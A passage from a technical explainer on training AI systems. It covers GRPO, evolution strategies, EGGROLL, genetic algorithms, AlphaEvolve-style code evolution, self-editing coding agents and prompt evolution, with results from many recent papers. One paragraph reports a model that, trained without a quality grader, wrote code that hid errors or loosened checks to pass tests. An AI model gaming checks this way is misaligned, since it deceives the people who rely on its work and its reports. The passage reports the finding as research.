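The full method has two brakes. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO maximises the average over tokens and answers of

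min(ρ·A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i) − β·D.

The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a right answer by more than 20% brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that distance.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which most answers are right or most are wrong. In a group of eight, a single right answer gets an advantage of 2.65, while each right answer gets only 1 if four are right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this extra weight as a bias, but notes that removing the division gives less weight to hard questions with only a few right answers, which may be the most useful ones.

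GRPO and related methods have become the main way to train language-model agents through discrete steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as "rapidly becoming the standard" for this purpose. Xiaomi used it to train the models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the larger of which has about a trillion parameters. At each training step, the model attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times each, producing roughly 25,000 runs and about three billion tokens. During training, which cost $2.6 million, its score on a test of long software tasks rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

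Xiaomi's larger model also contains a discrete step, a router that sends each token to 8 of 384 sub-networks. When the engineers trained the router with reinforcement learning, the share of nearly idle sub-networks in one layer rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. They froze the router and trained everything else, which is a simple option when a discrete step already works well enough.

### Noisy estimates and long runs

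A policy gradient can be right on average and still be too noisy to use. In the two-action example, single runs gave 0.7 or 0 when the true value was 0.21. Halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. A trainer can check for excessive noise by computing the gradient from two separate batches of runs. If the two gradients point in very different directions, most of each is noise.

A developer can sometimes replace part of the sampling with an exact calculation. DeepSeek first used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to match the probabilities of more than ten of them. The new model still had to sample its own answers, but at each position DeepSeek compared the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, which was possible because both models' probabilities were available. Earlier work had estimated the mismatch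 from only the sampled token. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes high variance and frequent instability to that shortcut. An exact calculation of this kind isn't possible for a fifty-round coding session, because its possible results can't all be listed.

Long sessions also make it hard to tell which action caused the result. GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this problem, cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins the run, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. The errors average out with enough runs, but the number needed can be very large.

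A log of what the agent did may not show how an action affects the expected reward. Zhang proves this with a simple case in which the agent's action always matches a hidden condition and the reward is always 1. The log is consistent with the action either raising or lowering the expected reward by a half. To find out which is true, someone has to restore the situation before the action and try a different action.

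Scoring individual steps can help. *EG-GRPO* (2026) gave search agents credit for steps that turned up relevant evidence. Average accuracy across five benchmarks was higher than with standard GRPO, by 4.96 points for a model with four billion parameters and 3.64 points for one with 30 billion. But another method with finer-grained credit did worse than standard GRPO on two of the benchmarks, so it matters how the trainer divides the credit.

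Xiaomi spent about an eighth of its larger model's reinforcement-learning budget on grading. For many coding tasks, a grader model compared the runs in each group and moved some of the advantage from clumsy solutions that passed the tests to better ones. When Xiaomi trained the smaller model without this grader for comparison, the runs grew longer and longer, and the code increasingly hid errors or loosened checks to pass. Because the reward was rising, these habits went unnoticed until auditors read the code.

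### Groups with equal rewards

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The advantage is then zero divided by zero, which standard software sets to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that such a group contributes nothing to the reward-driven gradient. The group can then affect the gradient only through the penalty for moving away from the reference model, if the trainer uses one.

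Groups with equal rewards are common when tasks are very easy or very hard for the model. With 16 attempts per task, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time almost never produces such a group. If it succeeds 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of groups, and at 99% they all succeed just as often. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 80% of prompts gave no gradient signal when training models to call tools. Trainers should track the share of groups with mixed rewards, because a flat training curve may mean either that the model has stopped improving or that hardly any of its attempts are contributing to the gradient.

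Many trainers discard the equal groups and sample more prompts until the batch is full. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that they can identify a useless group only after spending the compute to generate it. Liu and colleagues instead skip prompts that the model recently answered correctly every time. For most of training, if all of a prompt's answers were correct in one pass through the data, there was a more than 80% chance that they would all be correct in the next.

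Groups in which every attempt succeeds can still be useful if a grader scores the quality of the solutions, as Xiaomi's did for some of its easier tasks. If every attempt fails, the group is harder to use, because the trainer needs partial credit, an easier version of the task or a better starting model. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made the model's most frequent answer more accurate, but did not raise the chance that at least one of its many answers was right. Later models have trained with far more computation and on a much wider range of tasks, so this finding may not apply to them. But if an agent never succeeds at a task and gets no partial credit, the policy gradient for that task is zero, however many attempts the trainer runs.

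## Training with evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) need no derivatives, whereas the policy gradient needs them inside the network that makes the choices. The trainer scores copies of the program with noise added to their parameters, then moves the original's parameters towards those of the copies that scored well. The program can contain integer weights, hard thresholds or calls to a search engine, as long as someone can run it and score the result.

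### How noise turns a jump into a slope

Let f(θ) be the reward that a program earns with its parameter set to θ. ES replaces f with the average reward of noisy copies:

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)].

Here ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), σ is the noise scale, and E means the average over all values of ε.

J is smooth even if f jumps. Each copy has parameters x = θ + σε, which follow a bell curve centred on θ. J(θ) is the average of f(x), weighted by the height of the curve at x. Changing θ shifts the curve but doesn't change the reward f(x) at any given x, so differentiating J only requires differentiating the curve, which is smooth.

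The rest of the derivation, which Sarkar and colleagues set out in full, uses the same log-probability identity as the policy gradient. The logarithm of the bell curve's height at x is −(x − θ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

dJ/dθ = E[f(θ + σε) · ε]/σ.

With many parameters, ε is a list of independent random numbers, one per parameter. The same formula then gives the whole gradient of J, and it uses only the numerical value of the reward.

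A simple example of a jump is a reward f that is 1 if θ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. J(θ) is then the probability that θ + σε is above 0, which is the normal distribution function evaluated at θ/σ. At θ = −1, the slope of f is zero, but the slope of J depends on σ.

| Noise scale σ | Share of copies past the jump | Slope of J at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10²³ | about 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.005 |
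| 1 | 16% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 46% | 0.04 |

When σ is 0.1, J has a nonzero slope, but no trainer could run enough copies to detect it. The slope is steepest when σ equals the distance to the jump. A larger σ makes it shallower because the noise outweighs the difference between starting at −1 and starting slightly higher.

The help-desk program shows the same effect. With θ at 0.45 and noise of scale 0.05 on θ, the average loss of the noisy copies has a slope of −0.20. Following that slope raises θ to about 0.59, where the program sends only one wrong reply. The sigmoid in the smooth version gave a similar slope, −0.25, but using it required the company to rewrite the choice and compute both replies. With ES, every copy makes the hard choice and sends one reply.

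### One training step

Qiu and colleagues use a plain form of the method:

1. Draw N random seeds. A seed is a number from which the software can regenerate the same noise at any time.
2. For each seed, generate the noise ε and add σε to the model's parameters.
3. Run this copy on a batch of tasks and record its average reward.
4. Subtract the mean of the N rewards from each reward and divide by their standard deviation. Call the result Z.
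5. Add α times the average of Z·ε to the original parameters, where α is the step size. The formula's division by σ is absorbed into α.

Here is one training step for the help-desk threshold, with θ = 0.45, σ = 0.05 and four copies. The reward is the share of correct replies.

| Noise ε | θ in this copy | Wrong replies | Reward | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.7 | −0.90 |
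| −0.4 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.7 | −0.90 |
| −1.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.30 |

The average of Z·ε is 0.75. With a step size of 0.025, θ rises from 0.45 to 0.469. Four other random numbers could easily have lowered θ. As with the policy gradient, halving the typical error takes four times as many copies.

The copies at 0.4 and −0.4 received the same reward, so their contributions cancelled. Many trainers create such pairs deliberately by running each ε together with −ε, a technique called mirrored sampling. The difference between the two rewards estimates the slope along that direction, and anything that changes both rewards equally cancels out. Qiu and colleagues left out this and other common refinements to test the basic method alone.

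The noise scale, σ, is the hardest setting to choose. If σ were 0.001 in the help-desk example, no copy's threshold would cross a message's score. All the rewards would be equal and the step would contain no information, as with GRPO's groups of equal rewards. If σ is too large, the copies start to fail even tasks that the unaltered model can do. A trainer can spot both problems by logging the spread of the rewards and comparing their mean with the unaltered model's reward. In several experiments, Qiu and colleagues set the step size to half the noise scale.

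Seeds make the method practical for large models because the noise can be regenerated instead of stored. The noise for a model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, so storing 30 sets would take about 420 gigabytes. Qiu and colleagues store only the seeds. Their software adds the noise to one layer at a time, runs the altered model, then regenerates the same noise and subtracts it. Machines sharing the work need to exchange only seeds and rewards, not the gradients that backpropagation would require.

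Each copy also picks the most likely word instead of sampling one, so its reward on a given batch depends only on its parameters. All the randomness comes from the noise in step 2.

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed ES in the mid-1960s at the Technical University of Berlin for engineering problems. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues used it, with shared seeds and mirrored noise, to train deep networks for simulated control tasks and games, and their results were comparable to reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues later reported that this work used 10,000 or more copies of the network, while Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440. Both figures are far above 30, and the networks were thousands of times smaller than today's language models.

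### Fine-tuning language models with 30 copies

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Every ES run used 30 copies, a noise scale of 0.001 and a step size of 0.0005. Each copy answered 200 puzzles per step for 500 steps, which made three million scored answers per run. The reinforcement-learning runs used the same number.

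| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 1B | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3B | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES won with every model, but the margin depends heavily on the implementation of the competing method. On the smallest Qwen model, one GRPO implementation reached at most 0.5% and another 13.0%. Qiu and colleagues list a search for good settings only for the implementations that mostly did worse. The stronger ones ran with a library's default settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

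ES runs were more consistent than GRPO runs in a separate experiment, in which Qiu and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model with seven billion parameters for short answers and repeated each run four times. The standard deviation of the final reward was 0.004 to 0.008 for ES and 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO. The experiment was very small, with two training questions and eight test questions.

On mathematics, ES roughly matched reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues used ES to train a Qwen model specialised for mathematics and compared it with three models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. On a standard set of 500 problems, the starting model solved 53.0%, the three reinforcement-learning models 78.0% to 80.6%, and three versions of the ES model 76.6% to 80.6%. The researchers chose the ES versions partly by scores on the test problems, which somewhat inflates the ES results.

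Qiu and colleagues also tested ES on two kinds of puzzle that the starting models almost always failed. On four-by-four Sudoku, a 3-billion-parameter model rose from about 2% to 69.5% in the paper's main results, though the appendix gives 66.5%. On puzzles from the original ARC-AGI set, which required writing a Python function to transform the grid, a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.2% to 29.5%. Much stronger models had passed that ARC score long before, and the researchers ran no reinforcement learning on either puzzle. Still, the gains show that ES can start from a success rate close to zero, where most GRPO groups would contain only failures.

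Qiu and most of the co-authors work at the software company Cognizant, so results from elsewhere are useful. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on grade-school word problems. Plain ES averaged 72.07%, slightly below GRPO's 73.26%. ES reached 73.53% once they gave more weight to questions of suitable difficulty and brought some questions back for further training. These differences are small, whereas ES had a large lead on Countdown.

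*Hyper-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls applying ES directly to models with billions of parameters "highly ineffective" because almost all random noise points away from any useful direction. The geometry is right, since in a space of seven billion dimensions, a noise vector's component along any one direction is typically about 1/84,000 of its length. But Qiu's and Sun's scores show that ES fine-tuning can work anyway, perhaps because only a few directions matter. Gu and colleagues get around the problem by running a few short rounds of gradient training, then searching over combinations of the resulting changes. This beat a version of GRPO by 1%, but it can't be used on a network that has no gradient.

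ES may also preserve more of a model's range of answers than reinforcement learning. According to the model card *Qwen2.5 Math 7B ES*, which accompanies *Beyond the Best Guess*, ES raised accuracy on the first try and kept the benefit of sampling more answers. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that ES has broader coverage than GRPO.

### EGGROLL and populations of a million

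Thirty copies are enough for some fine-tuning, but training a network from random weights takes far more. Running that many copies is slow on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fastest when they load a matrix of weights once and apply it to many inputs. In ordinary ES every copy has its own matrix, so the GPU spends most of its time loading weights.

Sarkar and colleagues solve this with EGGROLL, which uses noise with a simpler structure. For a layer whose weights form a matrix M with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary ES draws 16.8 million random numbers for each copy's noise matrix. EGGROLL draws only 8,192, as two columns of 4,096 numbers, a and b, and multiplies them into a rank-one matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢ·bⱼ.

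The software never has to build the noisy matrix. For an input u, the layer's output is

M·u + σ·a·(b·u).

Every copy uses the same M, so the processor can calculate the first term for all copies in one batch. For the second term, it only has to calculate the number b·u and multiply the column a by it. On the same hardware, EGGROLL processes text at up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. For models with a billion parameters and large populations, it trains about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES.

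Each copy's noise is a rank-one matrix, but the update is a weighted sum of these matrices, and a sum of enough rank-one matrices can equal any matrix. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the EGGROLL update approaches that of ordinary ES as the number of parameters grows. In 16 game and control environments, EGGROLL matched the 2017 method in seven, beat it in seven and did worse in two.

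EGGROLL also did well against GRPO when both had the same hardware and time. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. A GPU could generate 1,024 answers in parallel for EGGROLL but only 64 for GRPO, which needs memory for backpropagation. RWKV-7 suits ES particularly well because, unlike a transformer, it processes text with a fixed amount of working memory. With Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally.

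The most unusual test is the language model with 8-bit integer weights, which Sarkar and colleagues designed without the smooth functions that networks normally apply between layers. Its only nonlinear operation is clipping numbers that no longer fit into eight bits. The largest run used 1,048,576 copies per step on a single GPU and reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for the transformer trained by backpropagation. This loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. With only two copies per step, the integer model did far worse.

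The transformer's loss of 3.58 is easy to beat. The model had six layers, each 256 numbers wide, and trained on batches of 16 text sequences with plain stochastic gradient descent. Developers normally use much larger batches and optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each parameter. For rough comparison, CodeSOTA's *Parameter Golf* tracks a contest for language models that fit into 16 megabytes and train in ten minutes. The contest's baseline scores 1.22 bits per byte and the best entry 1.06, though on a different collection of text. The integer model shows that ES can train a network from scratch when it has no usable gradient, but not that ES can compete with well-run backpropagation where a gradient exists.

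Sarkar and colleagues also converted an existing model with seven billion parameters to 8-bit integers, which left it unable to solve any of a set of grade-school word problems. Training with EGGROLL restored part of that ability. This may be the more practical use, since backpropagation can do the compute-intensive early training before the conversion.

### When ES follows the ordinary gradient

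Sarkar and colleagues prove that the noisy gradient estimate from ES matches, on average, the gradient that backpropagation would compute, if σ is small enough for the number of parameters, d.

A list of d random numbers of size σ has a length of about σ√d, so with more parameters, the same σ puts the copies further from the original model. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as d grows, the copies get closer to the original. Provided f is smooth near the current parameters, it is nearly linear over that small distance, and the average ES update approaches the ordinary gradient of f, even if f has jumps further away.

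If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the reward's curvature can still affect the update. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even for some smooth rewards. In practice, trainers tune the step size to keep training stable.

For a model with seven billion parameters, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and the noise scale of 0.001 used on Countdown was about 80 times larger. This comparison alone doesn't show whether those runs followed the ordinary gradient, because the theorem describes how σ must change with d and gives no cutoff for a particular model.

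In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, each copy of the model always chose the most likely next word, and the reward depended on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. A tiny change to the weights almost never changes any of the words, so the ordinary gradient of this reward is zero nearly everywhere. Training worked only because the noise was large enough to change some answers, just as it carries some copies across the jump in the step-function example. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES also beat reinforcement learning on Countdown because the noise smooths the reward, but they have no direct evidence yet.

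The right noise scale σ therefore depends on the reward. With a small σ, the method estimates the gradient of a smooth reward, which backpropagation could supply with far less computation. If the reward changes in jumps, σ has to be large enough for the perturbations to reach them.

### Scoring the relation between two answers

ES can also train a model on how its separate answers relate to each other. Park, Meyerson and colleagues used this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) to teach language models to recognise which questions they can answer.

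They put each trivia question to the model twice, in separate conversations. In one, the model had to answer the question. In the other, it had to say only whether it knew the answer. The reward depended on the combination:

| | Model says it knows | Model says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Its answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

A simpler reward, based only on the match between the two, taught the model to answer every question with "I don't know" and to report, accurately, that it did not know. The combined reward removes the incentive to withhold a right answer.

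Backpropagation cannot handle this reward directly, because the software's comparison of the first answer's text with a reference has no derivative, and no chain of arithmetic connects the first conversation to the second. ES only has to run each altered copy through both conversations and record the combined score.

Park and colleagues measure sensitivity by comparing how often a model claims to know the answer when it is right with how often it does so when it is wrong. They convert both rates to positions on a bell curve and subtract the second from the first. Zero means that the claims contain no information about whether the answer is right. Measuring only how often claims match results would be misleading here. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results 91% of the time, mainly because it got 93% of the questions right and almost always claimed to know the answer, but its sensitivity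 was only 0.68.

A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters started at 0.20. The published figures imply that it claimed to know the answer for 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. After ES training, the share was still 58% for questions it got right but had fallen to 23% for those it got wrong.

| Training of the 1.5B model | Sensitivity | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% |
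| Supervised | 0.40 | 38.8% |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% |
| ES | 0.93 | 41.9% |

GRPO's 0.70 shows that a policy gradient can also train on such a reward. It too needs the reward only as a number, and it can raise or lower the probability of the words in both conversations. ES still did better, including on a model with three billion parameters, where it reached 1.02 and GRPO reached 0.87. ES also raised the larger model's share of right answers from 36% to 51%, while GRPO left that share almost unchanged.

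The improvement carried over to a format the models had not trained on, in which a single prompt allowed them to reply "I don't know". The larger model answered correctly or admitted ignorance appropriately on 78% of questions, up from 60%. Sensitivity also improved on three other question sets and in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, although GRPO did better than ES with the larger model in Korean.

To check whether the model was merely recognising familiar topics, Park and colleagues taught the smaller model facts about invented events, then trained it with ES on the ordinary trivia questions. Its sensitivity on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and it still answered about 51% of questions about them correctly. When trained with PPO or GRPO instead, the model forgot nearly all the invented facts before its sensitivity could improve. However, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic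 Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that ES does not always preserve what a model has learned.

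## Training with genetic algorithms and program search

A genetic algorithm, like ES, makes altered copies of a program and scores them. ES then moves a single set of parameters by a weighted average of the noise, whereas a genetic algorithm keeps the best copies and makes the next ones from them. Because a genetic algorithm doesn't average candidates, they can differ in structure as well as in parameter values. For example, one may contain a branch that another lacks, which would make the two impossible to average.

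### Two generations of the help-desk program

Suppose the company starts with four versions of the help-desk program that differ only in θ. It scores them on the ten test messages and keeps the two with the fewest wrong replies as parents. The next generation is an unchanged copy of the best version and three mutated copies of the parents. Keeping the unchanged copy, called elitism, prevents the best score from getting worse, as long as a program gets the same score every time it runs.

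| Generation | Version | Wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | θ = 0.20 | 3 |
| Start | θ = 0.45 | 3 |
| Start | θ = 0.50 | 2 |
| Start | θ = 0.70 | 2 |
| First | θ = 0.50, unchanged | 2 |
| First | θ = 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59 | 1 |
| First | θ = 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46 | 3 |
| First | θ = 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76 | 3 |
| Second | θ = 0.59, unchanged | 1 |
| Second | θ = 0.59 + 0.05 = 0.64 | 2 |
| Second | θ = 0.59, new branch for "password" | 1 |
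| Second | θ = 0.50, new branch for "locked out" | 1 |

In the first generation, mutation only adds a random number to θ. This is enough to bring θ to 0.59, where only the urgent message at 0.41 still gets the wrong reply. Changing θ further cannot correct that reply without making others wrong.

In the second generation, a mutation may also insert a branch that sends every message containing a certain phrase to the urgent table. Suppose the message at 0.41 reads "My password fails and I'm locked out", and the routine message at 0.29 asks how to change a password. A branch for "password" corrects the reply to the first message but makes the reply to the second wrong. A branch for "locked out" corrects the first reply without making any other reply wrong, but it appeared in a version with θ at 0.50, which still gets the message at 0.55 wrong.

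Recombination, or crossover, builds a child from parts of two parents. A third generation could combine the threshold of 0.59 with the "locked out" branch, and the child would make no mistakes on the ten messages. ES could have found the threshold, but it could not have added the branch because it only changes the values in θ. Recombination works well here because the threshold and the branch work independently. If a branch works only with its own parent's threshold, the child may be worse than either parent.

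Selection can also discard useful candidates. It removed the version with θ at 0.20 after one round, even though that was the only one of the first four to answer the message at 0.41 correctly. To preserve diversity, some trainers run several separate populations, or islands, and occasionally copy candidates between them. Others use MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates by a trait such as program length and keeps the best one in each range, so that short programs don't compete with long ones.

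### Evolving the weights of game-playing networks

Researchers trained small networks with genetic algorithms as early as the 1980s. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the method still worked on networks with more than four million parameters, which learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Each generation had about 1,000 networks. To make a new network, the researchers copied a parent chosen from among the best and added random noise to all the copy's parameters, as evolution strategies do. They did not use recombination. Because a mediocre network can have one lucky game, they tested the top ten on 30 more games each before choosing the elite.

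They compared the results with published scores for ES, A3C (a policy-gradient method) and DQN (which learns to predict the future reward of each action). They also tested random search, which generates many untrained networks and keeps the best. The table shows four of the 13 games.

| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
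| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |

Excluding random search, A3C had the best score in four games and each of the other methods in three. The comparison is rough because DQN trained on only a fifth as many frames as the genetic algorithm but took seven to ten days, while the genetic algorithm took about four hours on one desktop computer.

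Random search beat DQN in three games and A3C in six, so some of these games were probably easier than researchers had assumed. The genetic algorithm still beat random search in all 13, which shows that selection helped. The genetic algorithm did less well at training a simulated humanoid to walk, taking about 15 times as long as ES and producing a slightly worse result. Such and colleagues could not explain this. One possible reason is that ES uses every copy's score, while a genetic algorithm discards most copies.

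In another experiment, a simulated robot in a maze earned more reward the closer it got to the exit, but pursuing that reward led it into a dead end. ES, DQN, the ordinary genetic algorithm and a close relative of A3C all failed to reach the exit. Another genetic algorithm reached it by ignoring the reward and selecting the networks whose behaviour differed most from earlier behaviour.

Later researchers applied the approach elsewhere. For example, *Direct evaluation of progression or regression of disease burden* (2022) used deep neuroevolution to assess whether cancer in the brain was getting better or worse. Four million parameters is still far fewer than the billions in the language models that Qiu and colleagues trained with ES. Since 2017, genetic algorithms have made their most visible progress on source code, where being able to change structure matters most.

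### From random edits to a language model's edits

Genetic programming applies selection, mutation and recombination to source code. It usually stores a program as a tree, with an operation such as "if" or "+" at each fork. Mutation replaces part of the tree with a random new part, and recombination swaps parts between two trees. The resulting programs are still valid but rarely better than the originals.

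Engineers also have to write the mutation rules by hand. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss important features of the problem. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so it can suggest edits that a programmer might try.

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2024, established this approach in mathematics. A language model repeatedly rewrote one short Python function, and an evaluator ran and scored each version to decide which ones to build on. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain grid with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins. It evolved at most 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of samples from the language model.

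Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can evolve whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and thousands of samples are enough. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
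2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to replace it with.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with easy tests so that it can drop weak candidates early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores. The database combines ideas from islands and MAP-Elites to preserve diversity.

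The original version used two Gemini models, a fast one to make many suggestions and a stronger one to make occasional better ones. Evaluating a single candidate could take around 100 hours of computation, which the system spread over many machines.

The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. A method from 1969 needs 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. This was the first improvement in 56 years among methods that can be applied recursively to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found the method by evolving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, changing the program's optimiser, loss function and starting values over 15 mutations. This resembles the division of labour that Chollet proposed between program search and gradient descent.

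To find out what evolution contributed, Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier successes. The results were clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on a sphere-packing problem, so the language model's knowledge alone doesn't explain the full system's results.

### What AlphaEvolve and its successors have achieved

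In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They usually had it evolve search programs, as in the matrix example. Calling a language model is slow, but the program the model writes can try millions of candidate solutions in, say, 100 seconds.

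On one simple problem, beating the published record cost only a few dollars in language-model fees. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost at least 15 times as much per token, so it was cheaper overall. But the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate solutions to a harder problem. Using only the strongest model was not always best, perhaps because weaker models add variety. Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve sometimes performs poorly when small improvements in the score do not lead towards a good solution.

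Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led to valid solutions. The difference probably depends on the problem, since a mathematician can often check a construction with a few lines of code, while experts in other fields may not realise that a requirement is missing until a candidate violates it.

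Google uses several of the evolved programs. One is a short formula that helps decide which machine in a data centre should run each job, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Another gives a 23% speedup to an operation used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports a 30% reduction in one type of DNA-sequencing error and a 20% reduction in the extra data that a Google database writes to storage. Google chose these examples, so they don't show how often an attempt fails. In July 2026, Google opened AlphaEvolve to all Google Cloud customers (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

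Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine when all three had the same budget.

Newer systems are designed to make better use of each evaluation. *PACEvolve++* (2026) splits the work between two language models. One proposes what to try next and is trained on the results by reinforcement learning during the search. The other, a stronger model, turns the proposals into code.

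In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) put a language-model agent in charge of each island. The agent keeps a record of earlier attempts and runs its own experiments on a program before submitting the next version. They tested the system with three language models on two tasks of designing problem-solving rules. It produced better programs than OpenEvolve or a version of the system without the experiments, including on test cases not used in the search. It also needed far fewer evaluations to match their final quality. The total cost was similar, presumably because the experiments offset much of the savings from running fewer evaluations.

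### Evolving an agent's own code

A coding agent is a program, so it can evolve too. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) started with a simple agent that could run commands and overwrite files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed an improvement and edited its own code. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive. The agents' language model stayed the same.

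The system favoured agents that had high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive had some chance of becoming a parent. Each new agent first attempted only 10 tasks, to save computation. Promising ones went on to 60, and the strongest to 200.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had added more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only the current best agent would have missed it. Versions of the system without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the edits, did worse.

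The SWE-bench score may overstate the improvement because it helped decide which agents reproduced, so tests outside the search are better evidence. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. A single run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models can make some of the code around them unnecessary.

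The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its archive or its rule for choosing parents. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, which also came later, can edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

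### Evolving prompts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) evolves the written instructions that a system gives to its language models, leaving the weights and code unchanged. It runs the system on a few tasks and shows a language model the full record, including the reasoning, tool calls and any error messages. The model works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool of candidates.

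In a comparison on six tasks using a Qwen model with eight billion parameters, GRPO raised the average score from 45.2 to 48.9 with 24,000 runs per task. GEPA raised it to 54.9 with an average of 3,936 runs, most of which it used to choose between candidates. GRPO did better on one task, a set of competition mathematics problems. GEPA can learn from fewer runs because an error message contains much more information than a single reward, although this helps only if the language model can interpret the message.

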